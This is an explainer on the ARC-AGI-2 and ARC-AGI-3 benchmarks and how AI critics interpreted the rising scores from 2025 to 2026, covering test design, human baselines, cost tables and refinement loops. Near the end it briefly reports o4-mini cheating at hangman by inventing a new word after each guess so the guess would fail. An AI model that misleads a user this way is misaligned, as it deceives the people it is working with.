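# How AI skeptics read the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 results, 2025 to 2026

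## What the ARC tests measure, and what critics had staked on them by early 2025

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded in 2024 with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the series as ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for a machine about as versatile as a person. Most people can solve the puzzles without practice, but for years the best AI systems could not. The tests therefore became central to an argument about scaling, the practice of improving AI models by adding training data, parameters and computing power. Skeptics of scaling hold that larger or longer-trained language models will not by themselves reach general intelligence.

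ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Leading models scored near zero on each at launch, but newer systems largely beat ARC-AGI-2 within about a year, and ARC-AGI-3 within six months under one of its two official setups. How much critics had staked on those results depends on what they had said about the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1.

### The format of a task

An ARC-AGI-1 task gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair shows an input grid of coloured cells and the output grid that an unstated rule makes from it. The solver then receives a new input grid and must produce its output. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and language models usually receive the colours as digits. The miniature below follows an illustrative task from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Here 0 marks an empty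 cell, 2 a red one and 8 a blue one.

```
Pair 1     2 0 0 8      ->    0 0 2 8

Pair 2     0 2 0              0 0 0
           0 0 0        ->    0 2 0
           0 8 0              0 8 0

Test       8 0 0 0 2    ->    ?
```

The first pair fits more than one rule. Red might move two cells to the right, or it might move towards blue until the two touch. In the second pair red moves down one cell, so only the second rule fits both pairs. In the test grid red therefore moves three cells to the left and stops beside blue, and the answer is 8 2 0 0 0. The solver has to write out the whole grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Current rules allow two attempts at each test grid. Chollet's original rules allowed three, to cover slips and the occasional ambiguous task.

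Real tasks are bigger and their rules less obvious, but they draw on the same few ideas: objects hold together and persist, things can pursue goals, small quantities can be counted and compared, and shapes have symmetries and insides. Chollet took this list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans understand at birth or soon after. No task requires language or facts about the world. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses more intricate rules, while ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small interactive games.

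### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet built the test to fit a definition of intelligence. AI researchers had mostly measured skill at particular tasks, but he thought this didn't measure intelligence, because a developer can "buy" skill with enough training data or hand-built knowledge. He gave the example of chess, which nobody is born knowing, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program's strength is evidence of its programmers' intelligence, but not necessarily of its own.

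He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. If two systems end up equally skilled, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

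Most of ARC's design follows from this. Each task has its own rule, which neither the system nor its developers know in advance, so preparation cannot replace learning. Each task gives only a few demonstrations, to limit how much experience the system gets. ARC also lists the starting knowledge its tasks assume, which is meant to put people and machines on the same footing. People do well because they have that knowledge and can recombine it on the spot. The neural networks of 2019 worked by relating new inputs to their training examples, and no training example was supposed to be close enough to an ARC task to help.

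Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predicted performance at anything else, and that a thousand tasks might overlap enough to permit shortcuts. He suggested that a machine solving ARC at human level would have a range of application close to that of human thought, but called such claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hopes that researchers in the 1970s had placed in chess. A later paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), similarly argues that a definition based so closely on one class of puzzle risks measuring only aptitude for that class. If ARC mostly measures skill at grid puzzles, then the low scores of language models were as poor a guide to general intelligence as high scores would be.

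### Hidden tasks and the price of an answer

A test of novelty works only if the tasks stay secret, so ARC Prize divides them into sets.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | Anyone | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | Anyone | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, plus companies whose models it tests | 100 | 120 |
| Private | A few trusted people | 100 | 120 |

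The private set serves an annual competition in which programs run without internet access. Commercial models cannot enter because they run on their makers' servers, and testing them would mean sending the tasks there. ARC Prize added the semi-private set for these models in 2024. It requires companies to agree not to keep the data, acknowledges that some may still leak, and compares public with semi-private scores to look for overfitting. The private set was not fully secure either. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimated in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, with each score revealing a little about them.

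Keeping the test tasks secret does not prevent brute force, because a program that tries enough candidate rules will eventually hit the right one. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the 2024 entrants, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs per task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. This method scored 43% on the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues estimated that it could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a score depends on both the method and the budget. Beginning with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize publishes a cost with every result because, according to its *ARC-AGI-2* page, money is the easiest measure to compare between people and machines.

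*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that some systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. In a 2025 example from The Decoder, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at about five cents per task, while the older o1-pro needed roughly eleven dollars for a comparable result.

Chollet's definition of efficiency, however, counts knowledge and experience, not dollars per task. In 2019 he mentioned computing cost only as something one might add. Prices also fall, so a system can look more efficient from one year to the next without any change in how it learns.

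### Five years of resistance, then o3-preview

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for a long time. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on the public tasks in 2020. The program that won that year's competition searched blindly through combinations of simple grid operations and solved 20% of the private set. By early 2024 the best score had reached only about 34%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers had by then scaled up their base language models more than ten-thousandfold. GPT-4o with plain prompting still scored only 5% on the semi-private set. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Chollet usually put the average person's score at about 85%, based on tests of paid online workers.

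The 2024 report concluded from the flat scores that progress towards AGI "had stalled" between 2020 and early 2024, as AI systems grew larger and memorised more without becoming more general. But the same report shows that the 2020 entries, nearly all of them blind search, had together solved 49% of the private set. If a method that nobody regards as intelligent can solve about half the tasks, then scores on those tasks, high or low, are weak evidence about intelligence.

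In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked them what would count against their view in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024). Chollet described language models as large memories that interpolate between stored patterns. He said that scaling them up makes them more skilled and useful but not more intelligent, and that the way forward was to combine neural networks with program search, in which a machine assembles a new program for each problem. Patel asked whether a score of 80% on ARC from the biggest model within a year would put language models on track for AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen, and said it would matter how the model did it, since training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass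 of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new to it.

The best private score rose to 55.5% during the competition. The leading teams relied on test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each task's demonstrations before it answers. On 20 December 2024, six months after the interview, OpenAI announced results for o3-preview, an early version of its o3 reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. O3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with a low computing budget and 87.5% with a high one.

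According to Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the cheaper run drew six answers per task and the more expensive one drew 1,024, and in each case the most common answer was used. Drawing about 170 times as many samples raised the score by twelve points. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the price. Mitchell gave $20 per task for the low setting and several thousand dollars for the high one. ARC Prize later thought the high figure might be $30,000. Knoop explained in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* that the price of o1-pro was a better proxy. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives $200 and $20,000.

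Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which is nearly the condition he had set in June. He thought o3 was probably searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as a program-search system searches through programs. On that explanation, the gain came from a new mechanism and owed little to size, which left his case against scaling intact. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed, and thought o3 might be one language model producing text in the ordinary way. If so, a language model had done what Chollet doubted one would do, but OpenAI had published too little to settle the matter.

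Chollet's estimate of what a pass meant had also been shrinking. In 2019 he speculated about a machine with nearly the range of human thought. In June 2024 he told Patel that a solution which avoided brute force would not necessarily be AGI but would probably be "a huge milestone". On 6 January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed some fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, but gave rather little indication of how close a system was to the human level. At least part of this caution predates o3, so it would be unfair to call it a retreat under pressure. Gary Marcus (2024), in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, quotes a passage in which Chollet expected the coming ARC-AGI-2 to cut o3's score to perhaps under 30%, even at high compute.

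### Where the critics differed

Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who now sits on the academic panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods, was less ready than Chollet to credit o3 with adapting. She found its performance "quite amazing" but had two doubts. The first was the amount of computation, which she initially called brute force. She withdrew the phrase because a trained network was guiding the search. The second doubt, which mattered more to her, was that a correct grid does not show that a system has grasped the concept behind the puzzle. She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout superbly until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. She argued that abstraction has to carry over to variations and to other settings, and that only tests of such variations could show whether o3 had it, which she left as an open question.

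Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise well near their training data and poorly beyond it. He called the ARC result impressive but saw no sign in it that this problem had been solved. Passing ARC, he wrote, may be necessary for AGI but is certainly not sufficient. His follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, discussed OpenAI's use of about 300 of the 400 public training tasks to train o3. Marcus accepted that the rules allowed this, but noted that people attempt the puzzles without such training and that OpenAI had not tested a version of o3 without it.

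In April 2025, OpenAI released the finished o3, which it said it had not trained directly on ARC. This model scored 41% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The drop from the earlier version's score would be expected if Marcus's objection were right. But the released model also differed in design and had less computing power available, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the change in training.

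In 2024 Knoop thought that beating ARC needed new ideas and would probably take years. He told Patel that the longer the test went unbeaten, the stronger the argument that progress had stalled. By that reasoning, a quick defeat ought to count against a stall, and Knoop had committed himself to that more openly than most. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, signed the 2024 report and shares its view that scaling alone had not increased generality up to early 2024.

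Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a firmer rule in spring 2025. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), Bouchard argued that failing the test shows that a system is not AGI, but passing it would not show that it is. Bouchard still considered the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard the best measure of progress towards AGI then available. Marcus drew a similar distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions, but he put far less weight on the test. He called it "a fine addition" to the existing benchmarks and agreed with the psychologist Brenden Lake that it should never have had AGI in its name.

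The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 experts for a March 2025 report, which the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

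## Near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2 and what critics concluded, March to June 2025

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3-preview's scores on the original test. Chollet and colleagues had begun work on it in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, though the timing of the release made it look like an answer to OpenAI. They wanted to remove tasks that blind search could solve and to measure human performance properly, which they had never done for ARC-AGI-1.

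Reasoning models still shaped the final version. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) said it had studied these models' failures and written new tasks around the weaknesses it found. It also removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entrant had solved in the 2020 competition. Because the test was built partly from things that current systems get wrong, those systems were bound to score low at launch. Their scores are better evidence that the weaknesses exist than of how severe they are.

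### What made the tasks harder

Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks had a single rule, such as "objects fall down", and people often saw the answer at once. ARC-AGI-2 tasks have bigger grids with more objects and combine several ideas. People took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one.

Some tasks contain symbols with a meaning. In one public example, coloured rectangles with holes form a key, where a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The AI systems that ARC Prize studied looked for symmetry, tried mirroring and noticed which elements were connected, but they did not work out that the rectangles stood for something.

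Other tasks have several rules that interact. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and puts each into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each position depends on the previous one, so it is practically impossible to find the last position without working through all the earlier ones. ARC Prize found that the same systems did well when a task had only one rule, or a few that applied to the whole grid.

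Rules can also depend on context. In one task, the solver must stack shapes along the side of the grid, and a cue such as outline colour determines whether each shape goes left or right. A model may infer that the shapes go to the side without inferring what determines which side.

A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, so a solver can fail these tasks either because it never found the rule or because it lost track while applying it. The second failure looks more like a problem of working memory than of abstraction. Nobody can tell from the score alone which one happened.

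### What people scored

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public to check that ordinary people could do the tasks. They worked in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, in 90-minute sessions held mostly in San Diego. Participants received $115 to $150 for coming and another $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and got 62% right. Looking at a grid for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so puzzles that people viewed briefly and skipped could count as failures.

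ARC Prize then limited its evaluation sets to tasks that at least two people had solved within two tries, the number AI systems get. It dropped tasks so alike that one program could solve both. It also balanced the public, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. On the remaining tasks, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% if every task counts equally. The launch announcement had given the average person's score as 60%, and the press reported that figure.

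The announcement also credited a "human panel" with 100%. ARC Prize had discarded every candidate task that fewer than two people solved, so the 100% follows from the selection rule. The Decoder took the panel to be ten experts, but no such group sat the test. The participants were not experts, and their occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles made no clear difference to their performance.

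For a comparison with a single model, the fair human baseline is therefore somewhere between 60% and 75%. On ARC-AGI-1, the launch table put the average person at 64.2%, far below the 85% that Chollet usually quoted. By these figures, people scored only about four points lower on the new test than on the old one, while ARC Prize expected o3-preview's score to fall by more than seventy points. That contrast is better evidence of a real difference between people and models than any low score alone, but it is imperfect because the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from public tasks and the ARC-AGI-2 average from hidden ones. ARC Prize also widened the gap through its choice of tasks, since it discarded those that people could not solve and sought ones that models could not solve.

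### The scores and why they moved

The table combines the launch figures, ARC Prize's April measurements, one figure from the technical paper's list of 14 May, and two from Knoop's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, which ARC Prize published on 5 June.

| Date (2025) | System | Setup | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | GPT-4.5 | Language model without reasoning training | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |
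| 24 March | o3-mini | Reasoning model, high effort | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| 24 March | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| 24 March | o1-pro | Reasoning model, provisional estimate | about 50% | 1% | $200 |
| 24 March | ARChitects | Winning program of the 2024 competition | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| 24 March | o3-preview | Low compute, ARC-AGI-2 score estimated | 75.7% | 4% | $200 |
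| 22 April | o4-mini | Reasoning model, medium effort | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| 22 April | o3 | Released version, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| 14 May | o3-mini | Reasoning model, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% | not listed |
| 5 June | o3 | Released version, high effort | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| 5 June | Claude Opus 4 | Reasoning model with a capped thinking budget | 35.7% | 8.6% | $1.93 |

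The 4% for o3-preview was an extrapolation. ARC Prize had carried some ARC-AGI-1 tasks over into the new test, and it used these to estimate how the December model would do on the whole test. By the same method, it estimated that the high-compute version might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task. This implies that a much larger budget would have raised the score about fourfold, which fits poorly with the title of a chart in the same announcement, "Scale is Not Enough". ARC Prize answered that a score achieved through such spending does not show intelligence, but that is a claim about efficiency and does not address how high the score could go.

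The released o3 scored 2.9% when it was tested in April. An update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* says OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from o3-preview. The new model could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It cost $2.52 per task at medium effort, about an eightieth of the estimate for o3-preview. The change from 4% to 2.9% is therefore not a decline, because the 4% was an estimate for o3-preview and the 2.9% was measured on a different model using far less computing power.

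Smaller differences mean even less, because the semi-private set has only 120 tasks. Each is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point, so a score of 3% amounts to three or four puzzles. The figure for o3-mini went from 0.0% in March to 3.0% in May. The launch announcement gave GPT-4.5 a score of zero, but TechCrunch's *A new, challenging AGI test stumps most AI models* reported a leaderboard score of around 1% that week. Chollet and colleagues advise against reading anything into scores below 5%, which they attribute to chance matches and crude rules of thumb. By that standard, the ARC-AGI-2 scores in the table from before June can't be used to rank the systems.

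The high-effort versions were harder to test. In April, o3 at high effort mostly timed out. It answered only 15 of the 120 tasks and got one right, a score of 6%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the easier tasks seemed to come back first, and it expected fuller testing to lower the scores. That happened on ARC-AGI-1, where o3 at high effort went from 82% on the 37 tasks it returned in April to 60.8% on the full set in June. On ARC-AGI-2 it finished at 6.5%, about the same as its partial result. The 3% that people quoted all spring was therefore the score of o3's medium setting, and the strongest setting scored about twice that. Both scores are far below the human average, but 6.5% is above the 5% line.

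### "Not AGI" and "not by this route"

People drew two conclusions from these scores, sometimes without distinguishing them. The first was that the AI systems of spring 2025 were not AGI, and the second was that the approach behind them could not lead to AGI. A score of 3% on puzzles that ordinary people solve more often than not is good evidence for the first conclusion. Supporting the second also requires a reason to think that developing the same approach further would not raise the score.

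Hardly anyone disputed the first conclusion. Critics aimed it mainly at Tyler Cowen, an economist who had called o3 AGI in April. Yarrow Bouchard's forum post of 1 May, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats the result as conclusive against Cowen and as clear evidence that the best models fell far short of human general intelligence. As described above, Bouchard added that a pass would not have shown that a model had reached that level. ARC Prize had made a similar point. According to The Decoder, the team thought a system could solve both versions without being AGI, and the foundation's interviewee said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the original test "does not measure AGI", because it covers only a narrow kind of learning.

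The asymmetry also follows from how the foundation defines AGI. It counts AGI as achieved when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A single unbeaten test therefore rules out AGI, while beating any particular test can't establish it, because other such tasks may remain.

Greg Kamradt made a stronger claim than "not AGI". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) credits him with writing, in the launch announcement, that ARC-AGI exposes "capability gaps that do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'". The wording is muddled, since it has the gaps emerging instead of the capabilities, but he evidently meant that making models bigger would not close the gaps. His claim was well supported for language models without reasoning training. They had been growing for five years with little effect on their ARC-AGI-1 scores, and GPT-4.5 still scored only 10% on that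 test and nothing on ARC-AGI-2.

He had much less evidence about reasoning models, which had been on the market for about six months and so had no long record of flat scores. Near-zero scores can also hide improvement. If a model has to get five steps right to solve a puzzle, it can improve from two to four and still score zero. ARC Prize acknowledged part of this problem in April, when it called ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive test for the time being and described ARC-AGI-2 as a measure for more capable future models. On ARC-AGI-1, the reasoning models in the table above scored from 16% to 76%, and the released o3 at high effort scored about six times as high as GPT-4.5.

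Knoop made the fullest argument about the approach itself in his June article. He thought o3-preview had ended the idea that training language models on more data was enough to reach AGI, and that the new idea was to give models more computing power while they answer. He described three ways of using it. A model can write one very long chain of reasoning. It can combine or revise pieces of reasoning, perhaps with a second model grading them. Or a developer can run the whole process many times and take a vote. Knoop observed that combining these techniques raises accuracy but sharply lowers efficiency, and he dismissed accuracy figures published without a cost as marketing.

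On ARC-AGI-2, he found "common and complete failure" in every major lab's systems. He took this uniformity as a sign that they all shared the same limitations, and he concluded "very confidently" that AGI still needed new ideas. Like Chollet, he thought the most promising approach was to combine neural networks with program synthesis, which can generalise from a few examples but struggles to find long programs. He thought o3 was already a step in that direction.

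One comparison in his tables supports him. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55 per task, while o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83, so spending nine times as much did not improve the score on this test. The gap is only about two puzzles, but a large benefit from the extra spending would have shown up.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. One would also expect uniformly low scores on a test whose makers had designed tasks around the failings of this class of system. And "complete failure" overstates the results in the tables. Four models scored above 5%, the level at which the foundation, in a paper made public two weeks earlier, expected a consistent signal to begin. On 20 May Chollet and colleagues could still report that no leading model had passed that level. Knoop did not discuss the change. He was right to call the test unsolved, since 8.6% is a long way from solving it, but that score was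 the first sign that results could improve.

It is also hard to know what would have proved him wrong. If a later reasoning model solved ARC-AGI-2, a critic could say that it must have contained a new idea, much as Chollet had said of o3-preview. Unless somebody specifies beforehand what counts as new, no result can disprove the claim. Knoop's preference for program synthesis is more specific and easier to test, but he presented it as the most promising route without claiming it was the only one.

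*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the bluntest version of the strong skeptical claim. It calls scaling existing models "forlorn" and lists six problems on which it says language models have made no progress, including generalisation, data efficiency and continual learning. Low ARC-AGI-2 scores are consistent with that claim, but the ARC-AGI-1 scores are much less so, because a rise from 5% to over 50% on unseen puzzles looks like some progress in generalisation, even if it was expensive.

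### What Chollet, Marcus and Mitchell said

Chollet's own comments at the launch were fairly restrained. On X he described the benchmark as a set of new tasks that people find easy but that "current AI struggles" with. He had been much harsher in January about failure on the original test, which he called a sign of "near-total inability to adapt" in a post that Willison reproduced. He could not easily have said the same of failure on ARC-AGI-2, because by his own account models such as o3 had already shown some fluid intelligence by passing the easier test. The launch announcement accordingly placed o3-preview at "zero to one" on the scale of fluid intelligence, and presented ARC-AGI-2 as a test of whether a system has a lot of fluid intelligence and uses it efficiently.

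Chollet's main theme was still the general case against scaling. On 16 June he gave a talk in San Francisco, *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI* (Chollet, 2025), which, according to its published description, explains why bigger versions of today's models will not be enough. He had held that view since well before ARC-AGI-2 existed, so the new scores were at most a further illustration of it.

The day after ARC Prize published its April results, Marcus (2025) wrote about the same round of testing in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*. He did not mention ARC-AGI-2, although the results included a 3% score on it. He focused on the older test, ARC-AGI-1, on which the released o3 had fallen well short of the 75% that OpenAI had advertised in December. He gave the new score as 56% (ARC Prize's report has 53%) and called it "still impressive, still useful". He added that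 a group at MIT had apparently reached 61% the previous November.

Marcus questioned OpenAI's honesty and compared the affair to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. That goes further than the evidence. OpenAI had already confirmed that the released system was different from the one it demonstrated and had less computing power behind it, so testing it was not a replication. Marcus had a stronger objection, which was that customers could not buy what they had seen in the demonstration.

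Mitchell appears to have published nothing about the ARC-AGI-2 scores in these months. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she had questioned whether a model that gives correct answers has understood the concept. Models gave almost no correct answers on ARC-AGI-2, so the results had little bearing on that question.

### Bouchard's forecast and the argument underneath it

Most of these conclusions came without a date, but Bouchard gave one in a footnote. It noted that Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2025, and said Bouchard would not be surprised if the top score on ARC-AGI-2 were still below 60% on 1 January 2026. This forecast was cautious. Bouchard gave no probability and admitted in the main text to having no idea how long the test would last. More boldly, Bouchard thought in the same post that models had become "somewhat better" over the past two years and would probably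 improve again, "but only somewhat", over the next two.

On 6 January 2026 Greg Colbourn, another forum member, replied that only eight months had passed and the top score was now 54%. Bouchard answered the next day, correctly, that the forecast had held, though only by six points, and that Musk's had failed. Bouchard did not revisit the bolder expectation. That expectation was informal, but it fits badly with a rise from 3% to 54% in a third of the time, on the leaderboard that Bouchard had recommended in May as the best available measure of progress.

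Bouchard now had more to say about the weaknesses of benchmarks. The reply quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had written that labs build training material resembling popular tests. Bouchard wondered whether companies had made their own versions of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but did not claim to know that they had. Bouchard also suggested that paid work in real settings would be a better test because it is harder to game, which may well be true but would have been just as true in May, when the scores were low.

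Another objection in the thread concerned Bouchard's other evidence besides ARC, a claim that o4-mini could not play the word game hangman. In one game, o4-mini answered that its secret word had no B, but the word turned out to be "butterfly". Ben West tried the game both as the guesser and as the one choosing the word, and at first found nothing wrong. When West used Bouchard's request for a harder word and a much vaguer clue, o4-mini stopped playing properly and made up a word after each guess so that the guess would be wrong. West still thought that it knew how to play. Bouchard replied that knowing how to do something can mean anything from managing it once to managing it every time. Because o4-mini played properly with one prompt but not with another, the games show that it is unreliable, which is a weaker finding than that it lacks the ability to play.

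Colbourn questioned the comparison with people. Bouchard recalled an explanation that many testers had lost interest and given up, but Colbourn doubted this because $5 is good pay for a couple of minutes' work. Bouchard then suggested that people with only 90 minutes might have skipped the harder puzzles to solve as many as they could. Colbourn also worked out that the 100% for humans pools the successes of about 400 people, and proposed that a fair test would pool all the AI models' answers in the same way. This was a fair objection to the 100% figure, but it doesn't affect Bouchard's original argument, which used the 60% average.

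David Mathers argued that solving every ARC puzzle could not be a requirement for general intelligence, because he was presumably a general intelligence and had failed to solve one of the public puzzles in a few minutes, despite a doctorate from Oxford. ARC Prize had used that puzzle, the one with the coloured rectangles and their holes, to show what people find easy and machines do not. Bouchard tried it too and admitted missing one of its rules.

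Mathers still expected to beat any AI across the whole set, but he objected that a failure rules out general intelligence only if it is much worse than people's failures, and how much worse is a matter of judgement. That judgement was easy when o3 scored 3%, but it is not easy at 54%, because many of the people in that conference room must have done no better.

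## How new models and refinement loops raised ARC-AGI-2 scores, July 2025 to early 2026

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 8.6% in June 2025 to 54% in December, and passed 84% in February 2026. Some of the systems were new commercial models used on their own. Others were programs by outside developers that had a commercial model propose an answer, check it and try again. If most of the gain came from these programs, it is weak evidence about what better models can do by themselves.

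### The verified scores

ARC Prize treats a score on the semi-private set as verified only if it ran the test itself. "It's not verified unless we verify it," Greg Kamradt said in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the foundation results for Grok 4 in July 2025, the foundation retested the model on tasks xAI had never seen.

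The table gives the main semi-private scores. Most of the 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and its annual review, published on 5 December (ARC Prize, 2025). The costs for Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The cost for Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini reasons for much longer before it answers, comes from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The GPT-5.2 scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which labels them as verified. The February 2026 figures come from the newsletter article *Gemini Takes the Lead* and a list by the software company IntuitionLabs.

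| Date | System | Developer's loop around it? | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | No | 15.9% | $2 to $4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, high effort | No | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| 1 September 2025 | Eric Pang's system, using Grok 4 | Yes | 26.0% | about $4 |
| 16 September 2025 | Jeremy Berman's system, using Grok 4 | Yes | 29.4% | about $30 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31.1% | $0.81 |
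| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | No | 45% | $77.16 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Early December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 54% | $30.57 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | No | 54.2% | not stated |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | No | 84.6% | $13.62 |
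| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 77.1% | $0.96 |

The per-task costs for Pang and Berman are the leaderboard's totals, $476 and $3,648, divided by 120 tasks. The $77 for Deep Think is provisional because ARC Prize priced the unreleased model at Gemini 3 Pro's rates.

Grok 4 was the first system to score clearly above chance. In a statement on the result, which Notebookcheck reprinted, ARC Prize described scores below 10% as noisy. Chollet and colleagues had set that threshold at 5% in May, so the foundation had become more cautious about low scores. Grok 4 exceeded both thresholds. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored lower than Grok 4.

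The small gaps between the top scores in December mean little. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Poetiq by 0.2 points, less than one puzzle. Both scored below the 60% to 75% that members of the public had scored. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that range in February, and the two Gemini systems exceeded it. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which left little room to tell the best systems apart.

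Developers also reported higher scores that ARC Prize did not check. The Decoder reported that Poetiq, a small AI company, claimed 75% on public tasks with GPT-5.2. In April 2026 another company, Noemon, posted 92.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, also on public tasks. IntuitionLabs lists 95.1% for Imbue and 97.9% for Confluence Lab, but neither result is on ARC Prize's community leaderboard. Public tasks are an easier test because anyone can train on them, and Poetiq itself found that many models do significantly worse on hidden tasks.

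### How a refinement loop works

A refinement loop produces a solution to a task, checks it, and uses the errors to improve it. It can check a solution without knowing the answer because every ARC task comes with demonstrations, and a rule that gets them wrong must be wrong.

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the version that held the record in September 2025, which had five steps.

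1. Grok 4 writes 30 candidate rules for the task in plain English.
2. Further copies of Grok 4 apply each rule to the demonstration inputs, as if these were the test. The program scores each rule by how many demonstrations it reproduces, with partial credit for the share of correct cells.
3. If no rule reproduces them all, the program takes the best five. For each one, Grok 4 sees the rule, the grids it led to, the correct grids and a map of the differences, and then rewrites the rule.
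4. If that fails too, Grok 4 sees the five best rules together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.
5. The program uses the best rule it has found to answer the test grid.

The loop therefore tries at most 40 rules per task. Berman's program for ARC-AGI-1 had evolved Python code in the same way, but he found the ARC-AGI-2 rules too intricate to write neatly as code, so he switched to English. Code does the same thing every time it runs, but a model has to carry out an English rule and can make mistakes. Showing Grok 4 more than two rules at once often left it without enough room to reason, and sometimes the extra material made its reasoning worse.

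An invented miniature shows two rounds. As before, 0 is an empty cell, 2 a red one and 8 a blue one.

```
Pair 1     2 0 0 0 0 0    ->    2 8 0 0 0 0

Pair 2     2 2 0 0 0 0    ->    2 2 8 8 0 0

Test       0 2 2 0 0 0    ->    ?
```

Suppose the model starts with two candidate rules.

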